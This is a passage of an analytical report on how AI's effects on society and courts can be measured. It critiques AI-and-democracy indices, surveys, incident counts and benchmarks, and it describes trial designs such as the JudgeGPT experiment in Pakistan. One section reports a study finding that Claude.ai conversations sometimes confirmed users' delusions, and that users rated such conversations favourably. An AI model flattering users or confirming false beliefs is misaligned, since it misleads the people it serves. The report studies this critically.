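Independent funding addresses the financial motive for manipulating scores. The World Bank ranked its own shareholders while selling some of them advice on improving their rank, and most of the employees who spoke to the lawyers raised this conflict of interest. An AI index that advised the companies it scored would have the same problem. The Institute for Economics & Peace and the World Justice Project have no member states to please, though grants that pay for including particular countries deserve watching. Business Ready is still a World Bank project, and one of its stated purposes is to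 support the bank's advisory services. Independent funding would not remove every motive, however. The investigators traced the Azerbaijan changes to one man's distrust of its government.

Outside audits vary in what they can catch. The European Commission's 2014 audit of the rule-of-law index took the data as correct, so it could not have caught a falsified answer. The English police inspectors went back to the original reports of crimes and found that a fifth of them had not been recorded. An index maker could run a similar check by having an outsider ask a random sample of respondents each year what they answered and compare their replies with the database. Machen and colleagues recommended routine independent audits of both data and ranks.

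They also suggested keeping the ranks within the team until the report is final, which takes almost no effort. Kim's office saw China's rank 20 days before publication. If his aides had first learned it from the printed report, they could not have asked for a different one.

Replacing ranks with profiles weakens the incentive to cheat, but probably also the incentive to reform. When China led an effort to have the Doing Business ranks removed, the economist Steve Hanke objected that this would destroy the report's usefulness as a policy tool. Sorting countries into broad groups is a compromise. With 190 countries in five equal groups, the third group runs from 77th to 114th, so altering the three data points that moved China from 85th to 78th would not have changed its group. Including Hong Kong, however, would have moved China to 70th and into the second group.

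## The measures proposed for AI and how they are built

Researchers have started to build measures of AI's effects on society, several of them modelled on indices of democracy or the rule of law. These measures differ most in what they score. Some rate countries or the companies that develop AI. Others use surveys of people about their own lives, counts of reported incidents, or analyses of chatbot conversations. This choice largely determines whether a measure could detect an effect on anyone.

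### Scoring what governments have promised

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an independent research organisation founded in 2020, publishes the AI and Democratic Values Index, which assesses whether a country's AI policies and practices respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Marc Rotenberg, who edited the first edition, CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), wrote in its preface that the World Justice Project was an impressive model. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranked 80 countries and placed Canada, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom highest.

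The centre's researchers write a report on each country and answer twelve questions about it. Each answer is yes, partially or no, as CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* explains on its page for an earlier edition. Rotenberg (2026), in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, lists the questions for the latest edition, which covers 90 countries and sorts them into five tiers. Four ask whether the government has endorsed a document, such as the OECD's AI principles or the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Three ask whether it has implemented one. The others concern public participation, access to policy documents, an independent agency and the transparency of algorithms. (The list includes public participation twice, presumably by mistake.)

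Rotenberg wrote in the first edition, "Endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much." Later scoring rules show how hard implementation is to measure. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) judged whether a country had implemented the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by Freedom House's labels of Free, Partly Free and Not Free. Those labels cover political freedom in general, so a rigged election could lower a country's AI score even if its AI policies had not changed. The same edition gave Canada, France, Japan and Korea top marks for implementing the OECD principles because they had been central to developing the framework and putting it into practice. But a country's role in writing the principles is poor evidence that its public agencies, such as benefits offices, follow them.

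The United States dropped to the third tier in 2026. Rotenberg says this was partly because it revoked an executive order on AI, withdrew from international bodies and rolled back transparency requirements. These are all acts of government, and the tier would be the same whether or not faulty software had caused any American to lose a benefit. Canada is in the top tier although its main AI bill failed to pass. The centre, which publishes the index, also helped to draft the Council of Europe treaty and campaigned for it, and governments get credit on one of the twelve questions for endorsing that treaty.

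The index is a valuable record of what governments have promised. Its 2026 edition has 1,739 pages and 8,546 citations, so a reader who doubts an answer can look up the evidence. The index is much weaker evidence of what happens to people. In *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*, Yoder and Randolph (2025) describe countries as progressing on UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation when they complete an assessment of their own readiness, as Cuba and Saudi Arabia have done. They acknowledge that enforcement remains a key challenge. The Global Index on Responsible AI, a rival index covering 135 countries, found that laws and commitments were spreading faster than the institutions to enforce them, according to the EU-Africa Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

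### Scoring how exposed a country is

A pilot index of 27 countries is meant to measure how vulnerable each is to AI-amplified democratic backsliding. It has five components: economic inequality, the information environment, divisions within the elite, state capacity and polarisation. The index puts its indicators on a common scale with min-max normalisation, and a country's overall score is the simple mean of the five components. Denmark scored highest, at 86.2, and China lowest, at 28.6. The top ten countries were all liberal democracies.

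That last result is partly built into the index. Only 29 of its 117 indicators are specific to AI, and the other 88 describe the health of a country's democracy. The makers included those 88 so that an authoritarian state would score worse than a democracy with the same AI capability, because they think even modest AI is dangerous under a government with few checks. If all 117 indicators had equal weight, a country scoring 50 on every AI indicator and 90 on every democracy indicator would total 80. A country with the same AI scores but 20 on every democracy indicator would total 27. That gap, which comes entirely from the democracy indicators, is nearly as wide as the one between Denmark and China. The makers may be right that AI is more dangerous in authoritarian states, but the ranking can't be evidence for that view because the index was built on it.

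They also leave missing indicators out of a country's average. A country with scores of 80, 80 and 20 would average 60, but it would average 80 if the third score were missing. The makers tested other choices and found that the ranking was robust except when they replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean. New Zealand then fell from 10th to 19th because it did badly on polarisation.

The makers want to measure exposure because harm to a democracy may be hard to reverse by the time anyone can measure it. That is a good reason to try, but a score given before the harm appears is difficult to check. A useful test would be to see, after a few years, whether the AI indicators had made the index better at predicting backsliding than an ordinary democracy index.

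### Scoring the companies that develop AI

*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes an AI Pluralism Index, which scores developers on how much the people affected by their AI systems can shape those systems. It has four equally weighted pillars: participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability. Coders look for public evidence of specific practices, such as an outside audit with published findings. Most marks are 0, 0.5 or 1. Counts, such as the number of languages a product supports, are scored on a logarithmic scale, so each addition raises the score by less than the one before. If the top reference value is 50 languages, the first seven add about as much to the score as the next 43.

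The rules are stricter than those of many policy indices. A company receives no credit for a statement of principles or a feedback form. It receives credit for a public consultation only if it records what it decided in response.

Companies keep much of what they do private, so the index has to deal with missing evidence. Mushkani calculates three scores for each pillar and then averages the pillars:

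known-only score = sum of marks ÷ number of indicators with a mark

lower bound = sum of marks ÷ number of all indicators

upper bound = (sum of marks + number of unknown indicators) ÷ number of all indicators

The pilot's published chart shows each company's known-only score and its coverage, which is the share of indicators for which coders found evidence. OpenAI came first with 0.32 and Anthropic second with 0.20. The bounds below are estimates that assume each company's coverage is the same in all four pillars.

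| Developer | Coverage | Known-only score | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic | 28% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.78 |

The two ranges overlap almost completely, and Anthropic's upper bound is higher because less is known about the company. Median coverage in the pilot was only about 18 per cent, so most of the ranges would be even wider. The pilot therefore supports the claim that coders found more public evidence for OpenAI, but not the claim that OpenAI gives affected people more influence.

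The known-only score also depends on how coders distinguish "unknown" from "no evidence". Suppose a developer earns full marks on two of ten indicators and has published nothing on the other eight. Its known-only score is 1 if the coders mark those eight as unknown, but 0.2 if they mark them as zeros.

Mushkani's plans for checking the index are good. Two coders score a sample of the evidence separately, and the results should correlate with other transparency measures without duplicating them. But the main text gives no agreement or correlation figures for the pilot. The codebook, scoring scripts and evidence are public, and anyone can challenge a score.

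Another proposed index would track how AI shifts power between technology companies, governments, universities and the public. Its designers cite V-Dem's expert-coded democracy scores as a precedent. They define power as a relationship in which one group can get another to do something. For each pair of groups, they want to describe the first group's resources, how it uses them, which of the other group's actions it can affect and by how much, and what each side gives up in the attempt.

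There are no scores yet. Representatives of the four groups would choose the indicators by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the answers and answer again until their views settle. Scoring could require a lot of data. The four groups form twelve directed relationships, because a government's power over companies is counted separately from their power over it. Each relationship has six dimensions, which makes 72 things to measure. Replacing the technology sector with ten individual companies would raise the number to 936.

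The designers sensibly doubt that all these dimensions can share one scale, and they propose publishing separate profiles as well as any summary. But they have already concluded from investment and other trends that technology companies are gaining power over everyone else. They may well be right, but the index will test this better if the experts choose indicators that could also show the opposite.

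### Asking people about AI in their lives

The Collective Intelligence Project repeats its Global Pulse surveys every two months in many countries. In *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*, Jackson describes questions about how AI is spreading, how much people trust it and what they expect from it. Respondents say, for example, whether their employer expects them to use AI and whether they know anyone who has lost a job to automation. The Global Pulse has no overall score.

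In the first results, respondents trusted AI chatbots to act in their interest more than they trusted faith leaders, civil servants or elected representatives, but less than they trusted family doctors. When asked directly whether they trusted AI more than their elected representatives, only 29 per cent said no, though the rest may include people who were unsure. Respondents also trusted chatbots more than the companies that build them. Jackson reports that this last gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but does not give the sample size or say how the project found its respondents. A low p-value does not rule out a skewed sample. If the survey recruited people online, for instance, it probably reached too many chatbot users.

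These questions record something that policy indices miss, but some of the answers are hard to interpret. Suppose everyone knows 200 people and job losses are spread at random. If one person in 1,000 has lost a job to automation, about 18 per cent of respondents will know such a person. If one in 200 has, about 63 per cent will. The share then has little room to rise, even if job losses keep multiplying. People may also be wrong about why a friend was laid off. The question is therefore a better measure of how visible automation has become than of how many jobs it has eliminated.

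### Counting incidents and classifying conversations

Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI. AI News, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor, which collects reports through a broader automated process, recorded 435 in January 2026, about fourteen times the AI Incident Database's monthly average for 2025. The totals therefore depend heavily on what each database collects.

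The 55 per cent rise in the first database does not show that AI became more dangerous to use. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use fell by about 22 per cent. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI failures. As with war deaths, a database can include only what somebody reports, and a person wrongly refused a loan may never learn that software made the decision.

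Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose an Incident Severity Score that would rate how severely incidents harm democracy, rather than only count them. It would combine the judgements of groups including engineers, elected representatives and affected communities across seven categories of risk, such as electoral misinformation and surveillance. They acknowledge that the method for weighting these groups assumes rational behaviour and may overlook strategic manipulation. Nobody has yet tested the score on documented failures.

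Researchers at an AI company can look for harm that nobody reports, because they have access to users' conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. The team came from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

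A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the severity of each type of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and appeared to send them almost unchanged.

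Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Severe potential for distorting value judgements or actions was rarer. Some conversations also showed signs that harm had already happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. These signs pointed to distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Both figures are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

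The researchers found that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a model that answered "mild" every time would pass as long as fewer than 5 per cent of the test conversations were severe. Errors also matter more when the thing measured is rare. A rate of 0.076 per cent means about 1,140 conversations. If the model had wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would account for 750 of them. The published confidence intervals allow for sampling error but not for this kind of mistake. The filter lowers the count, because it misses slightly more than a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe.

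An average rate also depends on what people talk about. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. Suppose the rate is 8 per cent for relationships and 1 per cent for everything else. If relationships grow from 5 to 20 per cent of all conversations, the average rises from 1.35 to 2.4 per cent, even though the chatbot has not changed. Sharma and colleagues found an increase between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had submitted with feedback. They do not attribute the increase to any particular model, because the mix of users may have changed.

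They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Trust and satisfaction may therefore be poor proxies for benefit. A rise in trust on the Global Pulse could mean that chatbots had become more reliable, or better at telling people what they want to hear.

Anthropic's models rated conversations with its own chatbot, and outsiders cannot repeat the work because the conversations are private. The findings are too unflattering to look like advertising. The researchers published their rating instructions, so another company could use them on its own data. An independent auditor with access to a sample of the original conversations would provide a stronger check.

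### What the measures have in common

| Measure | Who assigns the scores | How scores combine | Checks on the scores | Does it record effects on people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Democratic Values Index | The centre's researchers | Twelve answers, then five tiers | Cited sources for each country | Hardly, mostly policies |
| Backsliding pilot | Makers, from existing data | Mean of five components | Other formulas and weights | No, exposure to future harm |
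| AI Pluralism Index | Coders, from public documents | Mean of four pillars | Upper and lower bounds, double coding | No, developers' practices |
| Power disparity proposal | Expert panel | Undecided | No scores to check yet | Possibly, depending on indicators |
| Global Pulse | Survey respondents | No overall score | Significance test on one finding | Yes, as people perceive them |
| Incident databases | Database staff or software | Simple count | Comparison between databases | Yes, if somebody reports them |
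| Claude.ai study | Language models | Separate rates | Human ratings, confidence intervals | Partly, mostly potential harm |

The measures that combine the most indicators into one score provide the least information about how AI has affected people. Governments and companies publish their policies, so researchers can score dozens of them without visiting a court or interviewing anyone. Most of the measures closest to people's experience have no overall score, but they depend on what people remember, what gets publicized or access to private data. No measure in either group assesses whether courts became fairer or elections more honest.

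The weights have little justification beyond convenience. In the AI Pluralism Index, a company's long list of supported languages can make up for a missing appeals process, because they fall under different pillars with equal weight. Mushkani tests how rankings change when the weights change, as does the backsliding pilot. As with the rule-of-law index, these tests cannot show that the weights are right.

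### Lessons from AI benchmarks

Benchmark designers have a similar problem, because they use a set of tasks to represent something they cannot observe directly, such as reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well designers deal with it. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models. For each paper, the reviewers recorded the concept the benchmark was supposed to measure, the task, the scoring method and the designers' claims.

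Most of the papers (78 per cent) defined the concept they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness, which have many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53 per cent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

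About 12 per cent of designers relied only on data that were easy to get, and another 27 per cent relied partly on such data. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Such an exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it does not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. An index of AI and democracy runs a similar risk when it uses a general freedom rating because one already exists for every country.

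The review's figures are approximate. Two reviewers read the same 46 papers, and their agreement beyond chance (kappa) averaged 0.52, so a different team might have reported somewhat different percentages. The overall finding would probably still hold, because the shortfall in statistical testing in particular is so large.

Two tests that Bean and colleagues describe would be especially useful for AI impact measures. A measure should correlate with other measures of the same concept, and it should correlate less strongly with measures of other concepts. If the backsliding pilot ranked countries almost exactly as a general democracy index does, it would fail the second test, and anyone could get nearly the same ranking without collecting data on AI. Bean and colleagues also recommend measuring the parts of a concept separately, which for the pilot would mean publishing the AI indicators apart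 from the democracy ones.

### Whether to publish before the measures are good

Supporters of early publication argue that an imperfect measure attracts attention and improves as people criticise it. Rotenberg's preface gives a precedent from the 1990s, when a few campaigners began a report on privacy around the world. The first version was a couple of dozen stapled pages full of typing errors, and some copies had pages missing. Readers sent in corrections, which later editions included. By 2006 the report had more than 1,100 pages and several hundred contributors, and privacy regulators discussed it at their annual meetings. The designers of the power index make a similar case, crediting the Human Development Index with drawing attention beyond income to health and education.

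Another argument for measuring now is that some data can't be collected later. Researchers in 2030 won't be able to go back and survey people about how much they trusted their courts in 2026, and without that baseline they will have to guess what AI changed. Jackson makes the related point that globalisation and social media were hard to understand while they were transforming societies.

The opposing worry is that early numbers become hard to change because people build on them before anyone has checked them. Benchmarks provide some evidence for this. Bean and colleagues found that 43 per cent reused data from earlier benchmarks, which can carry old flaws into new tests. The Global Peace Index also still builds on the weights its panel set in 2007. But improving a measure can make it harder to compare over time. The AI and Democratic Values Index has added new texts to its questions over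 the years, so a country's score can change because the questions have changed.

Measures become fixed most quickly when rules depend on them. Sahoo and Chhawacharia propose making their severity score mandatory for some political uses of AI within two to four years and letting committees shut down systems that exceed a threshold. Mushkani recommends that public buyers require minimum lower-bound scores from AI suppliers. If a ministry set that minimum at 0.10 today, OpenAI would probably be the only developer in the pilot to qualify, largely because it publishes more documents. Every later change to the index could then affect whether other suppliers can win contracts.

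The better argument is that survey answers not collected this year are lost for good, but it supports collecting and publishing indicators, not combining them into a score, because anyone can choose weights in 2030 and apply them to data from 2026. Without a ranking, campaigners would get less attention in the meantime. But until the makers have tested their measures against outcomes, they could publish the separate figures with their margins of error and ask buyers and regulators not to set thresholds on them.

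## Separating AI's effect from other causes

Suppose a country's civil justice score falls from 0.60 to 0.55 in the three years after its courts start using AI. AI may have slowed the courts down. Or it may have sped them up while a budget cut did more harm than AI did good, in which case the score would have fallen further without AI. The score is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which happened.

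The World Justice Project states that its index "is not intended to establish causation" and recommends using other analytical tools to look for causes. Comparing countries that adopt AI early with the rest doesn't isolate AI's effect, because the two groups probably also differ in wealth, staffing and much else that affects courts.

### How an index dilutes an effect

An effect can also be too small to notice in an overall score. Violent demonstrations carry 3.8 per cent of the Global Peace Index. On the scale in the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026 Report* (2026), a country scores 3 if it has a few violent protests with some deaths, and 4 if violent protests are frequent and a material number of people die. That is a serious deterioration, but its effect on the overall score is:

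3.8% × 1 point = 0.038

If AI-generated rumours caused a quarter of the deterioration, they would account for a change of just under 0.01 on a scale from 1 to 5.

In the 2026 edition, for example, the United States' score for violent demonstrations worsened by 37.5 per cent and its overall score by 4 per cent, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. Because scores can't go above 5, the demonstrations score rose by at most 1.36 points, which added at most 0.052 to the overall score. A change of that size can still move a country down several places in the ranking, but the drop would not show how much AI contributed, if at all.

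Using the demonstrations score alone removes the dilution but doesn't establish cause. Suppose a fabricated video of police beating a child sets off a riot in a city where people already distrust the police. Both the video and the distrust were necessary for the riot. Each could be blamed for all of it, so a claim that AI caused 30 per cent of a country's unrest means little until its author states the comparison. For the riot, someone could at least try to estimate what would have happened in the same city without the video.

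*AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026) draws on interviews with 40 people who work on the subject and describes AI as an accelerant in political and economic systems already under strain. This is informed opinion, not a measured effect. If it is right, the same tool will have different effects in different countries, and there is no single worldwide effect to find.

### Designs that can isolate an effect

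The most reliable way to estimate what would have happened without AI is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives it. If 100 judges get an AI assistant by lottery and 100 do not, the two groups should be alike on average in skill, workload and enthusiasm, and a later difference larger than luck would produce is probably due to the assistant. Researchers should compare everyone who was offered the assistant with everyone who wasn't, including judges who were offered it but never opened it. Comparing only the judges who used it with the rest would bring back the differences that the lottery removed.

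Courts often adopt software at different times, without a lottery to decide the order. Researchers can use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in courts that adopted the software with the change in courts that did not. Here are invented figures for the average number of days to a decision.

| Courts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted AI | 200 | 170 | −30 |
| Did not adopt | 220 | 210 | −10 |

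effect = (170 − 200) − (210 − 220) = −20 days

If we looked only at the adopters, we would attribute a 30-day improvement to AI, although courts without it also became 10 days faster. We would attribute 40 days to AI if we compared the two groups only after adoption, although the adopters were already 20 days faster before. Subtracting the other courts' improvement from the adopters' gives 20 days, but this estimate is right only if both groups would have changed equally without AI. That assumption fails if, say, the adopting courts had new presidents who bought the software and also cancelled adjournments. It would be more believable if earlier records showed that the gap between the groups had stayed near 20 days for five years.

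When courts adopt AI in several waves, the later adopters can serve as the comparison for the earlier ones. Using earlier adopters as the comparison for later ones is risky because the earlier ones may still be improving. If early adopters are still gaining ten days a year from AI when a late adopter starts using it and also gains ten days, the late adopter will seem to have gained nothing by comparison.

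A third approach is to trace a single event back to its causes, using documents, software logs and interviews. This can show convincingly that AI contributed to one wrongful arrest or one invented precedent, but not how often such errors happen or how many similar ones AI prevented.

### Trials of algorithmic advice to judges

The longest-running experiments in courts concern whether to release people before trial. In many American courts, judges see a score that estimates how risky release would be. Ben-Michael (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed an experiment that randomised, case by case, whether the judge received a recommendation based on such a score. The recommendations did not improve the accuracy of judges' cash bail decisions. Replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made the decisions less accurate. The language model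 dates from 2024 or earlier, so its result is weak evidence about current ones.

Accuracy is hard to measure here even with random assignment. If a defendant stays in jail because he cannot pay bail, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer trial in Utah, which also assigned recommendations at random and did not tell defendants which group they were in. The researchers could see all the information the judges had at the time, which makes it easier to estimate how a judge would have treated similar defendants.

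*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Even an accurate score doesn't change a decision if the judge ignores it or had already reached the same view, so testing the software alone would not show whether it affects what judges decide.

### An AI assistant for Pakistan's judges

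The largest experiment on AI in a state institution took place in Pakistan's trial courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 judges from 118 districts to three groups. The first group of 1,197 got the chatbot and training in using it for judicial work, the second group of 180 got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the third group of 182 got only the general course.

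Training greatly increased how much judges used the software. The judges with specific training submitted about 212 more prompts each than the control group, while those with general training submitted only about 25 more. A government that bought the software without training judges to use it would probably have concluded that they didn't want it.

Pakistan publishes case statistics by district, not by judge, so the researchers used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect on the courts' output. They compared districts where more judges had joined the first wave of training, in March 2024, with districts where fewer had. A district with the median exposure, where about a fifth of judges had been trained, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3 per cent of the average. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise.

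This is the best available evidence that AI can speed up a court system, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3 per cent increase, each of them must have resolved nearly a third more cases. Judges report deciding about 115 cases a month, so that would be roughly 440 extra cases each a year. The trained judges submitted only a little over 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks, so each prompt would have produced about two extra decisions.

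The course may have improved how judges worked in other ways, or judges may have passed on what they learned to colleagues, though Mehmood and colleagues found no sign of benefits spreading to the control group. Districts where many judges volunteered may also have already been improving, since the timing of each volunteer's training was random but judges chose whether to volunteer. However, districts with more and fewer trained judges had followed similar paths before 2024, and when the researchers randomly reshuffled the assignments 1,000 times, they rarely found so large an effect. Even so, the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

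The figures on resolved cases also can't separate the chatbot's effect from the course's, because the judges who got only general training started in 2025, after the published court statistics end. By the time of the follow-up survey, 55 per cent of the control group said they often used generative AI, so the survey compares judges who had JudgeGPT with a group in which many used other AI tools.

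The evidence on quality is encouraging but limited. The data cover only appeals within the trial courts, and reversals by higher courts may take years to appear. A language model also compared each judge's written opinions from before and after the training. It rated the later one better in about 59 per cent of comparisons for trained judges and 42 per cent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model about 71 per cent of the time and with each other 73 per cent of the time. But the judges submitted the opinions themselves as part of the course, and might have picked ones they were proud of.

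In about a fifth of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked the model to do something close to judging, such as assessing which decision was right or writing an order with little input from them. Under a thick definition of the rule of law, this matters more than speed. A backlog figure would improve whether or not the judges checked the model's answers.

### Why more Americans are suing without a lawyer

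Chatbots were not given to the public at random, which makes their effect harder to separate from other causes. In the United States, people without lawyers used to file about 11 per cent of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. That is 41,490 lawsuits, compared with an average of about 23,000 a year between 2005 and 2022, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. *The New Pro Se*, a study of 2.8 million federal filings, found nearly the same rise, from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent. Both studies count federal lawsuits, so their agreement shows that the rise happened but doesn't help to explain it.

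The evidence for AI's role is the timing of the increase and the kinds of lawsuit in which it occurred. The share had been stable for two decades, and it rose most in cases where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes. It hardly rose in patent and securities cases, which require extensive expertise. Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. Everyone with an internet connection got access to each model at the same time, so they could only compare the share with earlier years.

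Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Filings started to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as households recovered from the pandemic with growing debts. People who fall behind on a credit card are more likely to end up in court and less able to afford a lawyer, while patent holders can usually pay for one. Rising debt would therefore widen the gap between the two kinds of case even if nobody used AI, which is a serious objection to using patent cases as the comparison group. The largest yearly jump came in 2025, when the federal government was also cutting back its enforcement of consumer protection and civil rights law, so some people may have sued over violations that an agency would previously have pursued.

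The Great Recession, which began in late 2007, should be a useful test because it hit poor households hard before there were chatbots, but accounts of its effect differ. The Georgetown response reports that self-represented filings rose 42 per cent between 2008 and 2012. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that the rise was nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013. Shah and Levy cite earlier research which found that the recession did not change the self-represented share. The three accounts probably count different cases, and until researchers agree on which cases to count, they can't use the recession to settle the argument.

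AI probably did contribute. According to Law360 Pulse, Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami also found large increases in injury and property cases, which a retreat by consumer and civil rights agencies would not easily explain. But the size of AI's contribution is unknown. Even a perfect count of complaints written with AI would not reveal it, because many of the people who filed them would have sued anyway and written the complaint themselves.

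The count is also far from perfect. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints through commercial detection software, which flagged 18 per cent of those from early 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses, but Proving It Is Another Matter*, one detector flagged from 10 to 98 per cent of the same Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers then calibrated their detectors on filings that cited nonexistent cases and so certainly involved AI. By this method, more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara complaints they examined showed signs of AI drafting.

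The same difficulty affects claims about who wins. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of complaints with signs of AI and 53.6 per cent of those without. AI may write worse complaints, or people with weaker cases may be more likely to need it. Nan Zhong, a software manager who sued four universities for rejecting his son, turned to AI after contacting about 80 lawyers and legal organisations without finding one to take the case. Some declined because they did not want to fight richer institutions, so a refusal does not prove that a case is weak. But weak cases must be common among those that lawyers refuse.

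A trial could answer the question that the filing statistics leave open. A legal aid office turns away many people because it lacks the staff to help them. It could offer a random half of them a good AI assistant and an hour of instruction, then check court records a year later to see how many in each half had sued and what became of their cases. Many in the other half would use a chatbot anyway, so the trial would measure the effect of better access to AI, not the effect of AI itself.

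### Counting invented citations

Filings with invented citations are the best-documented court incidents involving AI. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court dealt with such filings. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). In any one of these cases, there is rarely doubt that AI was the cause, because few lawyers would make up a precedent that the other side can quickly look up.

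The total is much harder to interpret. The database "does not track the (necessarily wider) universe of all fake citations", according to its own description, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. A fake is counted only if somebody notices it and a court writes about it. The number of filings written with AI is also unknown, so nobody can calculate an error rate.

Charlotin's quarterly case counts for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and he may be right, but part of it could be delay in finding cases. Subtracting the four quarters from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025. If the extra cases are older decisions that Charlotin found later, the counts for recent quarters will grow as well. The fourth quarter's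 drop is harder to attribute to delay, because at its current pace the quarter would end at about 200 cases, little more than half the third quarter's count.

The British count seems to suggest the opposite. Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) listed 76 confirmed and suspected cases by 3 September. Eight weeks later, the same barrister's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100. But a running total can only rise, and this one includes suspected cases. British lawyers may be making more mistakes, or judges may have got better at catching them.

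Charlotin does not consider invented citations a major problem, given how few cases there are. That seems fair as long as the courts catch most of them, because a fake precedent that nobody notices does more damage than one recorded in the database.

### From opinions to unrest

Experiments on political persuasion are easier to run than experiments on courts. Researchers can randomly assign thousands of volunteers to discuss either a policy or something else with a chatbot, then ask both groups whether they support the policy. If 52 per cent of the first group support it and 48 per cent of the second, the conversation shifted opinion by four percentage points.

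A four-point shift among volunteers who agreed to talk to a chatbot would not mean AI could move a national vote by four points, because most voters would never start such a conversation. The effect might also fade within weeks, and a rival campaign's chatbot might push people back. Even a lasting change in opinion would not show an effect on social stability, because people can change their minds without rioting.

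An experiment on unrest itself would have to compare towns, and it would need many of them because violent demonstrations are rare. If 2 per cent of towns have one in a normal year, researchers would need about 3,800 towns in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 3 per cent. No ethics board would let them spread false rumours in half of those towns either. They would have to rely on events they did not plan, such as a chatbot company launching its service in one language a year before another, and use difference-in-differences to compare the change in unrest between the two language regions.

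### Measuring what AI does to a court system

Suppose a justice ministry wants to give judges in its 40 district courts an assistant that summarises files and drafts judgments. It could draw lots so that 20 courts start in January 2028 and the other 20 a year later. Every court would still get the assistant, and for one year the second group would show what would have happened without it. If all 40 courts started on the same day, the ministry would lose that comparison and could not tell what effect the assistant had. Drawing lots for whole courts is better than for individual judges, because colleagues share advice and a faster judge may take cases from a slower one.

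The baseline should cover all of 2027, before anyone has the tool. It needs to include a survey of which AI the judges already use, because if many judges in the comparison courts use AI too, the trial will understate the effect of having AI at all. In an American survey from December 2025, 22.4 per cent of federal judges said they used AI for work weekly or daily, and over a third said they never had, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*. The true figures could be quite different, because only 112 of the 502 judges selected replied, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026).

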